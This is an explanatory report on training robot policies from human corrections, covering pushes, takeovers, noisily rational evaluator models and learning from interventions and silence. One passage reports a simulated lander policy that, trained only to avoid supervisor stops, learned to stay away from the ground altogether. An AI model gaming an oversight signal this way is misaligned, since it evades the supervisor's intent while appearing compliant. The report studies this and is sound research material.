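# Correction-based feedback for training robot policies and plans

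## What counts as a correction

In correction-based feedback, a person changes something a robot or other AI system has done or is about to do, and a learning algorithm uses the change to improve the system's later behaviour. It suits tasks where people can more easily see that something is wrong than write down what would be right. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, date some of the earliest methods to 2008 and 2009. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, start from the premise that people often push a robot on purpose because it is doing the task wrongly, so the push carries information about what they want. Ordinary robot controllers instead treat a push from a person as a disturbance and return to the original motion once the person lets go.

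Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, on a path that passes over an open laptop. The evaluator, meaning the person who watches the robot and corrects it, can correct this mistake in four ways. They can push the arm aside, an example used in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023). They can take over as the operator, using remote controls to steer the cup around the laptop before handing control back. They can say "further left", or they can open the planned path on a screen before the arm moves and add a point that the cup must pass through. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that turns sentences into changes to the plan, either extra constraints on the path or intermediate goals.

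At each moment the robot is in a state, which includes the positions of its joints, the cup and the laptop, and it takes an action, such as sending a command to its motors. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through or plans to go through. A policy is a function that maps what the robot observes to its next action, while a plan is a path or list of steps that the robot works out before it acts. A reward function scores behaviour by how well it serves the person's aims. The robot has no direct access to this function, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function might not exist where the aims are a matter of taste. The robot can instead learn a reward model, which is an estimate of the reward function and is usually a neural network.

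With these terms, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a correction in one line. Let ξ be a segment of a trajectory that starts at time t and lasts H steps. The evaluator sees ξ, finds it imperfect, and supplies a change Δξ such that

ξ + Δξ ≻ ξ

where ≻ means that the person prefers what stands on the left to what stands on the right. For the cup, ξ is the stretch of path over the laptop, Δξ is the sideways shift, and their sum is the path around it. The definition requires an improvement and nothing more. A path that clears the laptop by a centimetre passes, even if the evaluator would have liked ten. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, reads corrections in the same modest way, as better than the behaviour they replace but not necessarily the best available.

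It is hard to know whether the relation ≻ holds. The experiments of Metz and colleagues involved no people. Expert policies generated the corrections, and the researchers kept only those that scored higher than the original under a known reward function, so the relation held by construction. With a real evaluator, nobody can run that check, because the reward function is what the robot is trying to learn. Evaluators can also be wrong about the facts. For agents that act in text-based environments, *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes treating a user's correction as a hypothesis until the agent's own observations support or contradict it. It is therefore safer to define a correction by its intent, as a change that a person makes to a particular output of the system in order to improve it. Whether the change improves the output is a separate, empirical question.

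### Corrections among other kinds of feedback

A correction responds to something the robot did or planned and supplies new behaviour. Other common kinds of feedback lack at least one of these properties.

| Kind of feedback | What the evaluator gives in the cup example | Responds to a particular output? | Supplies new behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The same path, moved clear of the laptop | Yes | Yes |
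| Demonstration | A complete delivery of the cup, from scratch | No | Yes |
| Comparison | "This path is better than that one" | Yes, to two outputs | No |
| Rating | "Three out of ten" | Yes | No |
| General instruction | "Keep drinks away from electronics" | No | No |

The most important contrast is between corrections and demonstrations, because both show the robot what to do. Metz, Lindner and colleagues classify a demonstration as absolute and hypothetical, because it stands on its own and concerns behaviour that the robot has not produced, and a correction as relative and observed. People seem to make this distinction without prompting. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) sorted statements about how to teach a robot into five groups, with separate groups for adjustments relative to the robot's attempt and for complete reference examples.

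Some spoken feedback is a correction and some is not. "Further left" is a correction because it only makes sense relative to a path, while "Keep drinks away from electronics" is not, because it would mean the same thing if the robot had never moved.

The literature uses the word "correction" inconsistently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the whole class "improvements", and reserves "corrections" for changes made after the robot has finished and "interventions" for changes made while it is acting. It separates the two because the original trajectory is on record once the robot has finished, whereas an interruption leaves the rest of that trajectory unobserved, so the learner has to estimate it. Celemin and colleagues instead distinguish absolute corrections, which give the robot the right action, from relative ones, which give only a direction, such as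 "a bit faster". A takeover is an absolute correction. This report uses "correction" for all of these, and "intervention" for the act of interrupting a running robot, whatever follows.

### Hard cases

If the evaluator presses the emergency stop just before the cup reaches the laptop, that formally counts as a correction. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret switching a robot off as a choice between the trajectory it was about to complete and one that is identical up to the stop and then stays still until time runs out. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use the same equation for stops and corrections and change only the alternative trajectory. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives the person more options by modeling a stop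 as a choice among stopping points along the path.

The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* classes emergency stops as supplementary feedback, too sparse to train a reward model alone, because they suggest no alternative action. Stops were also the least informative of the kinds of feedback compared in calculations by Larian and colleagues on a small simulated problem, where five stops left the widest range of reward functions possible and five demonstrations left the narrowest. A stop alone is better described as an intervention. It becomes a correction when the evaluator also supplies a replacement for the stopped motion.

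A takeover that runs to the end of the task is hard to tell from a demonstration. If the operator takes control in the first second and delivers the cup, there is no robot behaviour to correct. A takeover halfway through is a correction because it records expert behaviour from a state that the robot's own mistake produced. The difference is a matter of degree. Celemin and colleagues describe DAgger, an algorithm that shares control between a teacher and a learning policy while recording the teacher's actions; when the teacher has control all of the time, it becomes plain imitation of demonstrations. The formal definition also requires an original behaviour to compare with the correction, and a takeover prevents the robot from completing one. Wang uses the rest of the robot's planned path instead, but a policy that picks one action at a time may not have a planned path.

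In *RaC*, a data-collection method for two-armed robots, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tell operators to step in when failure looks imminent, return the robot to a familiar earlier state, and only then complete the current step of the task. They call the return a recovery segment and use "correction" only for the part that completes the step. A recovery segment ends in a state like those that full demonstrations pass through before the moment of intervention, and a corrective segment ends in a state like those that demonstrations pass through after it. They note that recovery "may even undo progress on a subtask".

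Whether such a takeover satisfies ξ + Δξ ≻ ξ depends on H, the length of the segment. When an operator lifts a half-hung shirt off its hanger and rehangs it, the first two seconds look like a loss, but the full twenty seconds are clearly better than the failure that was coming. The sensible unit to score is the whole takeover, because a learner that scores short clips separately could wrongly learn from the first clip that taking the shirt off was a mistake.

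A correction can also repair one fault and cause another. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, observe that dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes its distance from the table edge, the length of its path and its posture. The evaluator may have cared about only one of these. According to the research abstract in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave*, real users do not isolate the fault, and the robot then struggles to tell which changes they intended. If the evaluator prefers the new path on balance, the correction satisfies the formal definition. If the cup now clears the laptop but knocks over a vase, the correction does not satisfy the definition, though it is still a correction by intent. Metz and colleagues' filter removed cases of this second sort from their simulated data,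 but data from people will contain them.

Ngui and colleagues propose a way around the ambiguity that also tests the definition of a correction. The evaluator leaves the arm's motion alone and moves the laptop until the motion becomes acceptable. Since nothing else has moved, the edit must be about the laptop. In a scene with a harmless cup next to the laptop, one of their models could learn from scene edits that the laptop was the thing to avoid, but none could learn this from changes to the arm's motion. Ngui and colleagues generated all the feedback themselves, so the test does not show whether ordinary users would teach this way. A trajectory includes the positions of objects, so a scene edit does change a trajectory in the formal sense. However, it does not change anything the robot produced, so it fits better as a related kind of feedback than as a correction.

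### A model of an imperfect evaluator

If corrections can miss their aim, a learner needs some account of how often they do. The usual one is a model of a noisily rational person, which Jeon and colleagues extend to almost every kind of feedback. They treat feedback as a choice from a set of options, where each option stands for some robot behaviour. The probability that the person chooses option c is

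P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the value of that behaviour under the person's reward function, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set, so P(c) is proportional to exp(β · r(c)). The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, all options are equally likely and the choice gives no information about the reward function. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best option, and in the limit the feedback becomes a hard constraint that the chosen behaviour must score at least as high as every alternative. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people settle for choices that, on average, fall within some margin of the best one, with a wider margin giving a smaller β.

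With only two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(corrected over original) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r_corrected − r_original)))

If the corrected path's reward is one unit higher than the original's, an evaluator with β = 1 prefers it about 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 about 95% of the time. If the difference is only 0.2 units, the evaluator with β = 1 prefers it 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. The formula depends only on the product of β and the difference in reward, so a careful evaluator with mild preferences looks the same as a careless one with strong preferences, unless something else fixes the scale of the rewards.

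The option set matters as much as β. Jeon and colleagues interpret the same physical push in two ways. In the first, the person chooses among all the pushes they might have made, so moving the cup five centimetres is evidence that five was better than two or ten. In the second, the person chooses between the original trajectory and the improved one, so the robot learns only that moving the cup five centimetres was better than not moving it. The second interpretation matches the formal definition of a correction. The first extracts more information from each push, but the person may never have considered the alternatives the model attributes to them. In either case, Bayes' rule converts the probability of a choice given a reward function into the probability of a reward function given the choice.

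### The claim about effort and skill

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) devote one paragraph to corrections in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey mainly about language models. In the method they survey, people evaluate a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the evaluations, and the system is then trained to score well on the reward model. Corrections fit this method easily because the reward model can learn to prefer the corrected example to the original, with the same kind of training loss used for comparisons. They cite robotics research that uses corrections to improve policies and plans, including work by Losey and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues. They also caution that corrections are "relatively high effort" and "depend on the skill level of the evaluator".

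That sentence cites no study and reports no measurement. It is plausible, since reshaping a path takes more effort than pointing to the better of two. But "relatively" depends on what corrections are compared with, and Casper and colleagues discuss them alongside comparisons, numerical scores, labels and language, but not demonstrations. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes shared control as more taxing than watching and judging but potentially less demanding than producing the behaviour alone. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists, among the field's standard modelling assumptions, that people trade precision against physical effort when they correct a robot.

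The skill a person needs may depend on the kind of correction. An operator who takes over from the robot must be able to do the task, while someone who says "a bit faster" only needs to know which direction is better. Celemin and colleagues report experiments in which robots that learned from such relative corrections performed the task better than their teachers could.

To test the claim about effort, a study needs people to give both corrections and a specified alternative on the same task, so that it can compare the time and strain of each relative to how much the robot learned. Testing the claim about skill requires keeping the kind of correction fixed and varying the people who give it.

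## Physical corrections as evidence about what the person wants

The most common way to treat a push as a disturbance is impedance control, a method from the 1980s that makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. Other controllers stop the arm, or let it go slack so the person can move it freely. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues pointed out in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that none of these responses changes what the robot is trying to achieve. If the plan carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, the person has to hold the arm aside until the cup is past the laptop.

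They argue that the robot chose its path because that path scored best under some reward function, so a person who deliberately pushes the arm off it presumably thinks another would be better. The robot's reward function is therefore probably wrong, and the direction of the push is a clue to how. Losey and colleagues, whose longer article develops the method and tests it further, express the same contrast between disturbances and corrections in terms of probability. A robot that treats a push as a disturbance in effect assumes that all pushes are equally likely whatever the person wants, so the push gives it no evidence about what they want. If it treats the push as a correction, it assumes that people tend to push in ways that improve the motion by their own standards, which makes the push evidence about those standards.

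This view has since become common. According to *TATIC* (2026), most existing approaches treat physical corrections as communication and use them to update the robot's reward function during the task.

### From a push to a new plan

The method needs a reward function simple enough to revise while the arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues use a weighted sum of features, where a feature is a number that measures one aspect of a trajectory, such as how far the cup stays from the laptop or how upright it is. If Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along a trajectory ξ, and θ is the list of weights, then

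R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

The designers supply the features in advance, and the robot learns the weights, starting with a guess. If that guess gives no weight to distance from the laptop, the best path is the straight line across it.

In principle, the robot could assign a probability to every possible set of weights and choose actions partly for what they would reveal. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for acting when part of the situation, here θ, is hidden. Solving one exactly for a robot arm takes far too long, so Bajcsy and colleagues use approximations. The robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights, plans as if that estimate were correct, and reasons about whole paths instead of individual motor commands.

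A push, however, is a force at one moment, and the reward function scores whole paths. The robot therefore has to guess which path the person had in mind. It does so by bending its planned path, ξ_R, in the direction of the push:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ A⁻¹ U_H

Here U_H contains the force of the push at the moment of contact and zeros at all other moments, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so the path curves smoothly around the point of contact instead of shifting at a single point, and it keeps its original start and end. A brief push to the left therefore makes the path swing left around the laptop.

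The robot then needs to know how likely the person was to ask for this path, given a particular set of weights. The answer is a version of the noisily rational model, with β absorbed into the weights and one term added:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

The added term is an effort penalty. It assumes that people dislike pushing the robot, and that their dislike grows with how far they have to move its path. λ sets how strongly it grows. Because the distance is squared, doubling it quadruples the penalty.

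To turn this expression into an exact probability, the robot would have to compare ξ_H with every other path the person could have asked for. Bajcsy and colleagues avoid this with Laplace's method, which approximates the whole comparison from the region around the robot's own path. After that step, only the difference between the two paths matters, and the best estimate of the weights follows a simple rule:

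θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

where α is a step size. Features that score higher on the person's path gain weight, and features that score lower lose it. Suppose the push raises the laptop-distance feature from 0.2 to 0.6. With α at 0.5, the weight on that feature rises by 0.2.

Finally, the robot plans the best path under the new weights and follows it, still yielding to the hand like a spring. The cycle repeats for as long as the person pushes. Losey and colleagues replan from the original starting point rather than the arm's current position. If they replanned from the current position, the person would feel no resistance, and so could not tell by touch whether the robot had changed course or needed another push.

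Changing the weights, instead of only the path, lets the robot apply what it learned to later parts of the task. A robot that learns to keep further from one obstacle will also keep further from the next. In a simulated version of the laptop task, Losey and colleagues compared this method with one that bent the path in the direction of each push without changing the weights. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections, while the path-bending robot needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

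Bajcsy and colleagues note that their update rule closely matches rules from two earlier methods, coactive learning and maximum margin planning, which improve the robot's next attempt at a task. Their contribution was to derive the rule from a model of the person and apply it during the current attempt. The approximations seem to reduce performance only slightly, at least on small problems. In a simulation with a single unknown weight, Losey and colleagues compared the fast method with a slower one that tracked a full probability distribution. On a normalised scale, the loss of reward was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the slower one.

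### What the effort penalty does

A small version of the cup example shows how a push becomes evidence and how strongly the inference depends on the effort penalty. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half that the person cares about keeping the cup away from the laptop. The person can leave the arm alone, give it a small push or give it a large one. For someone who cares, the small push has a benefit of 1 and the large push a benefit of 1.5. For someone who does not, neither push has any benefit. The effort penalty is 0.25 for the small push and 1 for the large push, which is twice as hard. Subtracting effort from benefit gives the net values below, and Bayes' rule gives the robot's belief after each choice.

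| What the person does | Net value if they care | Net value if they do not | Belief that they care, β = 4 | Belief that they care, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Small push | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Large push | 0.5 | −1 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

With β = 4, a person who cares chooses the small push with probability e³ / (1 + e³ + e²), or 0.705. A person who does not care chooses it with probability e⁻¹ / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), or 0.265, since a noisy person sometimes pushes for no good reason. With equal priors, the push raises the belief that the person cares from 0.5 to 0.705 / (0.705 + 0.265), or about 0.73. With β = 1, the same push barely changes the belief because the person's choices are much noisier. Doing nothing can be more informative than a small push. At β = 4, it lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.05, because a person who cared would almost certainly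 have stepped in.

Without the effort penalty, the net values become 0, 1 and 1.5 for a person who cares, and all zero for one who does not. At β = 4, a small push now lowers the belief that the person cares to 0.26. If pushing took no effort, someone who cared would probably have pushed harder, so a small push would suggest indifference. With the penalty, the robot can interpret a small push as a sincere correction from someone saving effort.

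The fast update rule loses most of this. The penalty is the same for every set of weights, so it drops out of the rule, as Bajcsy and colleagues observe. The penalty could still have affected the update through the comparison with other possible pushes, but the rule's approximation removes that comparison. In the cup example, the same shortcut would compare each push only with not pushing. A small push at β = 4 would then raise the belief to 0.98, which is too high compared with the full model's 0.73. Without a push, the belief would stay at 0.5, whereas the full model would change it.

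Whether people really trade precision against effort, as the penalty assumes, is an empirical question.

### Do people find it easier to correct a robot that learns?

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a seven-jointed robot arm with ten people from the Berkeley community who had technical backgrounds but no experience with the robot. The arm carried a cup in three tasks and made a different mistake in each: tilting the cup, holding it too high above the table, or passing it over a laptop. Each participant did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that used impedance control and did not learn. The researchers chose the correct behaviour and showed it to participants beforehand so they could measure how closely the arm matched it.

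With the learning robot, people pushed with less total force and for less time, and the arm came closer to the desired path (p < 0.0001 for all three differences). On a seven-point survey scale where higher was better, the average score for whether the robot understood what the participant wanted rose from 1.7 to 5.1, and the score for how little correcting it needed rose from 1.25 to 5.1. However, the learning robot was no more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly.

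The study gives good evidence that a robot should learn from pushes instead of ignoring them. It is weaker evidence on how corrections compare with other feedback, since the only alternative tested was a robot that could not learn. The tasks also favoured the method, because the robot already had the feature that mattered and had only one weight to learn. The researchers asked participants to intervene as little as possible, so the study could not test whether the effort penalty describes how people behave without that instruction.

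### Pushes that change more than the person meant

When a push changes several features at once, a robot using the basic rule learns from all of them. Suppose someone presses the arm down to bring the cup closer to the table but accidentally tilts it, improving the height feature by 0.4 and worsening the uprightness feature by 0.15. The robot learns to carry the cup lower, but it also learns that spilling matters less, which the person then has to undo.

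In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), Bajcsy and co-workers addressed this problem by having the robot assume, at each moment, that the person is trying to change only one feature. The robot puts all features on a common scale, picks the one that changed most, and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, it changes the weight on height but not the weight on uprightness. The person can still teach several things, because the robot may pick a different feature a moment later.

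Losey and colleagues derive this rule from a model of an ideal corrector. If this person wanted to change only the weight on height, their push would change the features exactly as they would change if the robot planned its best path with the new weight. The robot can therefore look for the single weight change that best matches the push. Calculating this precisely is too slow, so they assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature, and the robot only has to find which feature changed most. This assumption is weakest where features move together, as height and tilt may do on a jointed arm.

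In simulation, the rule made no difference when the person corrected perfectly. It helped when the person's corrections were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards their own body. With the rule, this simulated person had to correct the robot during an average of 3.56 time steps, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated every weight at once.

The results with people were more mixed. Twelve participants, eleven with technical backgrounds, corrected the arm in two tasks, knowing which learning rule it was using. In one task, only the arm's height above the table was wrong, while in the other the cup's angle was wrong too. When both features needed correcting, learning one feature at a time brought the final weights significantly closer to the right ones. When only the height needed correcting, learning one feature at a time preserved the cup's angle better but left the height further from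 its target. In both tasks, this method led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned.

Even so, Losey and colleagues found no significant difference in how long or how hard people pushed, so the saving in the simulation did not appear with real people. The path the arm followed was not better overall either. The rule did give the robot a better estimate of what people wanted in the harder task, and it spared them some frustration.

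Other methods try to reduce the ambiguity by changing the learning rule or by asking for more information. Ngui and colleagues cite StROL, which makes learning more tolerant of noisy and suboptimal feedback. *QuickLAP* (2025) keeps the weighted features and the noisily rational model but adds spoken explanations, because a push shows what to change but not why. *TATIC* allows for another kind of ambiguity, since a person may push the arm to request a different task as well as to adjust the current motion. It infers both from brief pushes, using forces estimated from the arm's own joints.

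### Corrections that only make sense together

The basic update also treats each push as independent evidence, which can fail when a person cannot fix everything at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. The person wants the bag to go somewhere dry without being squeezed or stretched, but can push only one arm at a time. They push one arm towards the dry area, which distorts the bag, and then push the other to restore its shape. A robot that considers the first push alone will infer that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

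Li and colleagues therefore score the whole sequence. Let ξ₁ to ξ_K be the paths that result from K successive pushes, each made by bending the previous path, and let a₁ to a_K be the pushes themselves. The accumulated evidence for a set of weights θ is

D(θ) = Σ δ^(K−k) R(ξ_k; θ) − γ Σ ‖a_k‖²

where both sums run over k from 1 to K. The first sum adds up the rewards of the successive paths. The factor δ controls how much the earlier paths count, and with δ below 1 the most recent path counts most. This reflects an assumption that people care mainly about where their corrections lead, but will not accept a disaster on the way, such as crushing the groceries to save a push. The second sum is the effort penalty again, with its own weight γ.

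A high D is not enough to show that θ is right, because some sets of weights give high scores to almost any behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore compare D(θ) with D*(θ), the highest score that any sequence of K pushes could have achieved under the same weights:

P(ξ₁, …, ξ_K | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ))

The probability is high when the person did nearly as well as anyone with those aims could have done. If only the destination mattered, the person could have done better without pushing the second arm to restore the bag's shape, so the second push is evidence that the shape matters. Unlike the fast rule, this method accounts for effort, because the robot compares what the person did with the best they could have done. Finding D* is slow because it requires searching over both the timing and the force of the pushes. The researchers did this in advance for a limited set of candidate weights,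 so the robot only had to calculate D during the task, which is quick.

They compared this method with two baselines that use the same model of the person. The Independent baseline scores each push separately, by the reward of the path it produces minus the effort, and multiplies the resulting probabilities. The Final baseline ignores the steps in between and compares the path after the last push with the robot's original path:

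P(ξ_K | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(R(ξ_K; θ) − γ‖ξ_K − ξ_R‖²)

It therefore has to wait until the person has finished correcting, which is too late to help with the current task.

In the first experiment, 15 people used a web browser to correct simulated robots that were heading for the wrong goal. With a single robot, the Final baseline was about as accurate as the sequence method, because people could correct the path almost perfectly and the end result showed what they wanted. With two robots that had to stay in formation, the Final baseline's accuracy dropped sharply, and the sequence method was again the most accurate.

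The second experiment used two real arms and a grocery bag. Nine people each gave five sequences of corrections, and the robot had to infer which of three sets of weights the person had in mind. The sequence method was right 82.2% of the time, the Final baseline 53.3% and the Independent baseline 31.1%. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time, so treating the pushes as independent did no better than chance. The probability the robot assigned to the correct weights sometimes started high and fell as more pushes arrived.

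Li and colleagues designed the task so that no single push could fix it, and the result may not be typical of simpler corrections. Choosing among three known candidates is also much easier than estimating weights from scratch. But the experiment still shows that more corrections can make a robot's estimate worse when its model of how people correct is wrong.

### When the robot lacks the relevant feature

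Every method so far assumes that the person's aims can be expressed with the features the robot already has. Suppose the robot has a feature for the cup's height above the table but none for its angle, and a person twists the gripper to stop the coffee spilling. The twist also changes the height a little. The robot can only learn about height, so it adjusts the weight on height. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports a case like this, in which the robot learned a false preference and its path began to oscillate.

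Tracking uncertainty over the weights does not solve the problem, because the robot would still be dividing its belief among hypotheses that are all wrong. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot estimate β from each correction and use it as a measure of confidence in its hypotheses. If a push looks close to rational under some set of weights, β is high and the robot should learn from the push. If it looks like noise under every set of weights, β is low and the robot probably lacks the feature the person is trying to correct.

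To estimate β quickly, the robot looks at how efficient the push was. It calculates the features of the bent path and then searches for u*, the gentlest push that would have produced the same features. If the actual push was u_H, then

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is again the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower and presses straight down will use little more force than necessary, so the difference in the denominator is small and β̂ is large. If a push lowers the cup only slightly but moves it a long way sideways, there was a much easier way to lower it, and height was probably not the point. An excess of 6 units of squared force gives a β̂ one sixth as large as an excess of 1. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) states the underlying idea in an earlier form: a relevant correction should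 be informative and also take little effort.

The robot then converts β̂ into a probability that the correction concerns a feature it has. For this it uses earlier recordings of pushes, for which the researchers knew what each person had been trying to correct. The weights change by the usual amount multiplied by a number w between 0 and 1:

θ_new = θ_old + α w (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

When the correction almost certainly concerns a known feature, w is close to 1 and the rule is the same as before. When it almost certainly does not, w is close to 0 and the robot keeps its old weights.

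The recordings came from 12 people who each tried to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from their body. The robot did not learn during the trials, so the researchers could analyse the same pushes with different sets of known features. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). When it lacked that feature, the pushes still changed its other features enough to mislead a robot that learned from every push.

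A separate study had 12 participants correct the arm in four tasks, and the robot had the relevant feature in two of them. Where the feature was missing, estimating β brought the arm's behaviour significantly closer to the target than always updating in full. Where the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, so the caution did not noticeably slow useful learning. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they did not rate it as better at completing the task or at understanding how they wanted it done. This is unsurprising, because a robot without a feature for the cup's angle can avoid learning something false but still cannot learn to keep the cup upright.

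The method relies more on the effort penalty than the others do. A person who can reach the arm only from an awkward side may push inefficiently for reasons unrelated to their aims, and the robot could discount a good correction as a result. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people push.

A missing feature can also go unnoticed if it coincides with one the robot has. In a related test with demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the cup while keeping it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of their paths also stayed well clear of a laptop, and the robot inferred from one such path, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people's paths showed no such pattern, and combining all 12 people's paths lowered the robot's confidence.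 Giving the robot more features would not necessarily help, because having more possible explanations increases the chance that a wrong one fits.

When confidence is low, the robot can ignore the correction, as it did in the study, or stop and ask the person what they meant. Bobu and colleagues also suggest switching to a richer set of hypotheses, which requires more data and computation. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) identifies the need for prior information about possible tasks as a practical obstacle in this field. Some methods avoid this need by learning a reward model without a predefined list of features.

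## When people intervene and what their silence means

When an operator takes over from a robot, their actions show how to do the task from that state, and the timing shows when the robot's behaviour stopped being acceptable. The operator's choice to watch without intervening before then can also be informative, as leaving the arm alone was in the cup example.

Interpreting people's interventions and silence requires a model of when they intervene. The simplest model assumes that a person has a fixed standard and intervenes as soon as the robot fails to meet it. Under this assumption, silence means that the person approves of what the robot is doing.

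### Silence as approval

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) base the algorithm in *Expert Intervention Learning* on this model. They assume that the expert considers some combinations of state and action good enough. While the robot stays within that set, the expert does not intervene, even if they would have acted differently. When the robot leaves the set, the expert takes over and steers it back.

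Each takeover therefore sorts the recorded steps into groups. The algorithm labels the robot's earlier steps as good enough and its last few steps before the takeover as bad, and it treats the operator's actions as examples to imitate. The robot learns a function Q(s, a), which gives the cost of taking action a in state s, and it always picks the action with the lowest cost. The labels become constraints on Q:

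- Q(s, a) ≤ B for steps that were good enough
- Q(s, a) > B for steps just before a takeover
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) during a takeover, where a is the operator's action and a′ is any other action

The researchers set the threshold B to zero. Q has to meet easier requirements than a value function in reinforcement learning, which has to predict total future reward. Q only has to separate acceptable actions from bad ones at that threshold and copy the operator during takeovers.

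There may be no function that satisfies every constraint, so the algorithm minimises the total violation. With B = 0, a good-enough step with a cost of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the total, while one with a cost of −0.2 adds nothing. After each round, the algorithm adds the new data to the old and refits Q.

Spencer and colleagues use a small example to show why the timing constraints matter. A robot at a fork can go left or right. The left road leads to a bad junction, where the expert always takes over and turns left. A robot that only imitates takeovers learns to turn left at the junction, but it learns nothing about the fork. It could imitate the expert perfectly and still keep choosing the left road, so the expert would have to keep taking over. The timing constraints heavily penalize the left road itself.

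The researchers tested Expert Intervention Learning on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to drive around a sharp corner. The car planned 15 steps ahead, so they labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, a distance of about three metres. The car learned to take the corner without collisions from 311 steps of expert control, or about one minute. HG-DAgger, which trains only on takeovers, needed 223 expert steps and half as much driving in total, but its final policy steered less smoothly. It scored 0.0217 on the researchers' measure of jerkiness, against 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for a human driver. A policy trained on full demonstrations still hit things after 1,680 expert steps. On the real car, using the silent periods made the driving smoother but did not make learning faster. In simulation, Expert Intervention Learning also learned from less data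 than the other methods.

The human expert in this test was told to intervene as consistently as possible. In a separate racing simulation, the researchers used an artificial expert that often gave very different scores to similar-looking states. The algorithm then labelled some bad states as good and some good ones as bad, and the car's performance stopped improving early. A simulated expert that intervened too readily also kept the car from making mistakes it could learn from, while one that was too tolerant taught it almost nothing.

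Even a consistent expert's silence may only mean that the robot is doing no harm. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether. How much silence reveals depends on what the supervisor objects to. Only the best policy goes uninterrupted if they object to every departure from the best action, but many useless policies do too if they object only to a single dangerous action. Pronovost and colleagues therefore keep the new policy close to an existing one that does part of the task.

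### What the person expects the robot to do

A person watching an arm move towards a glass jar has to decide whether to intervene before the arm reaches it. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore model the decision as depending on what the person expects the robot to do. It also depends on the stakes, since people are more likely to step in for a glass jar than for a plastic one. Their formula is

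P(intervene) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c)

In this formula, Q is a value, so higher is better, unlike the costs in Expert Intervention Learning. The symbol a_h is the action the person would take, E[Q(s, a_r)] is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability.

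Suppose c is 1. If the person expects the robot to hit the glass jar, their own action might be worth 3 units more than the robot's, so they intervene with probability Φ(2), or 98%. For the plastic jar, the difference might be only 0.5, so they intervene with probability Φ(−0.5), or 31%. Silence near the glass jar is therefore strong evidence that the person expected no collision, while silence near the plastic jar is weak evidence. If the controls were awkward and c rose to 3, even someone who expected the robot to hit the glass jar would stay silent half the time.

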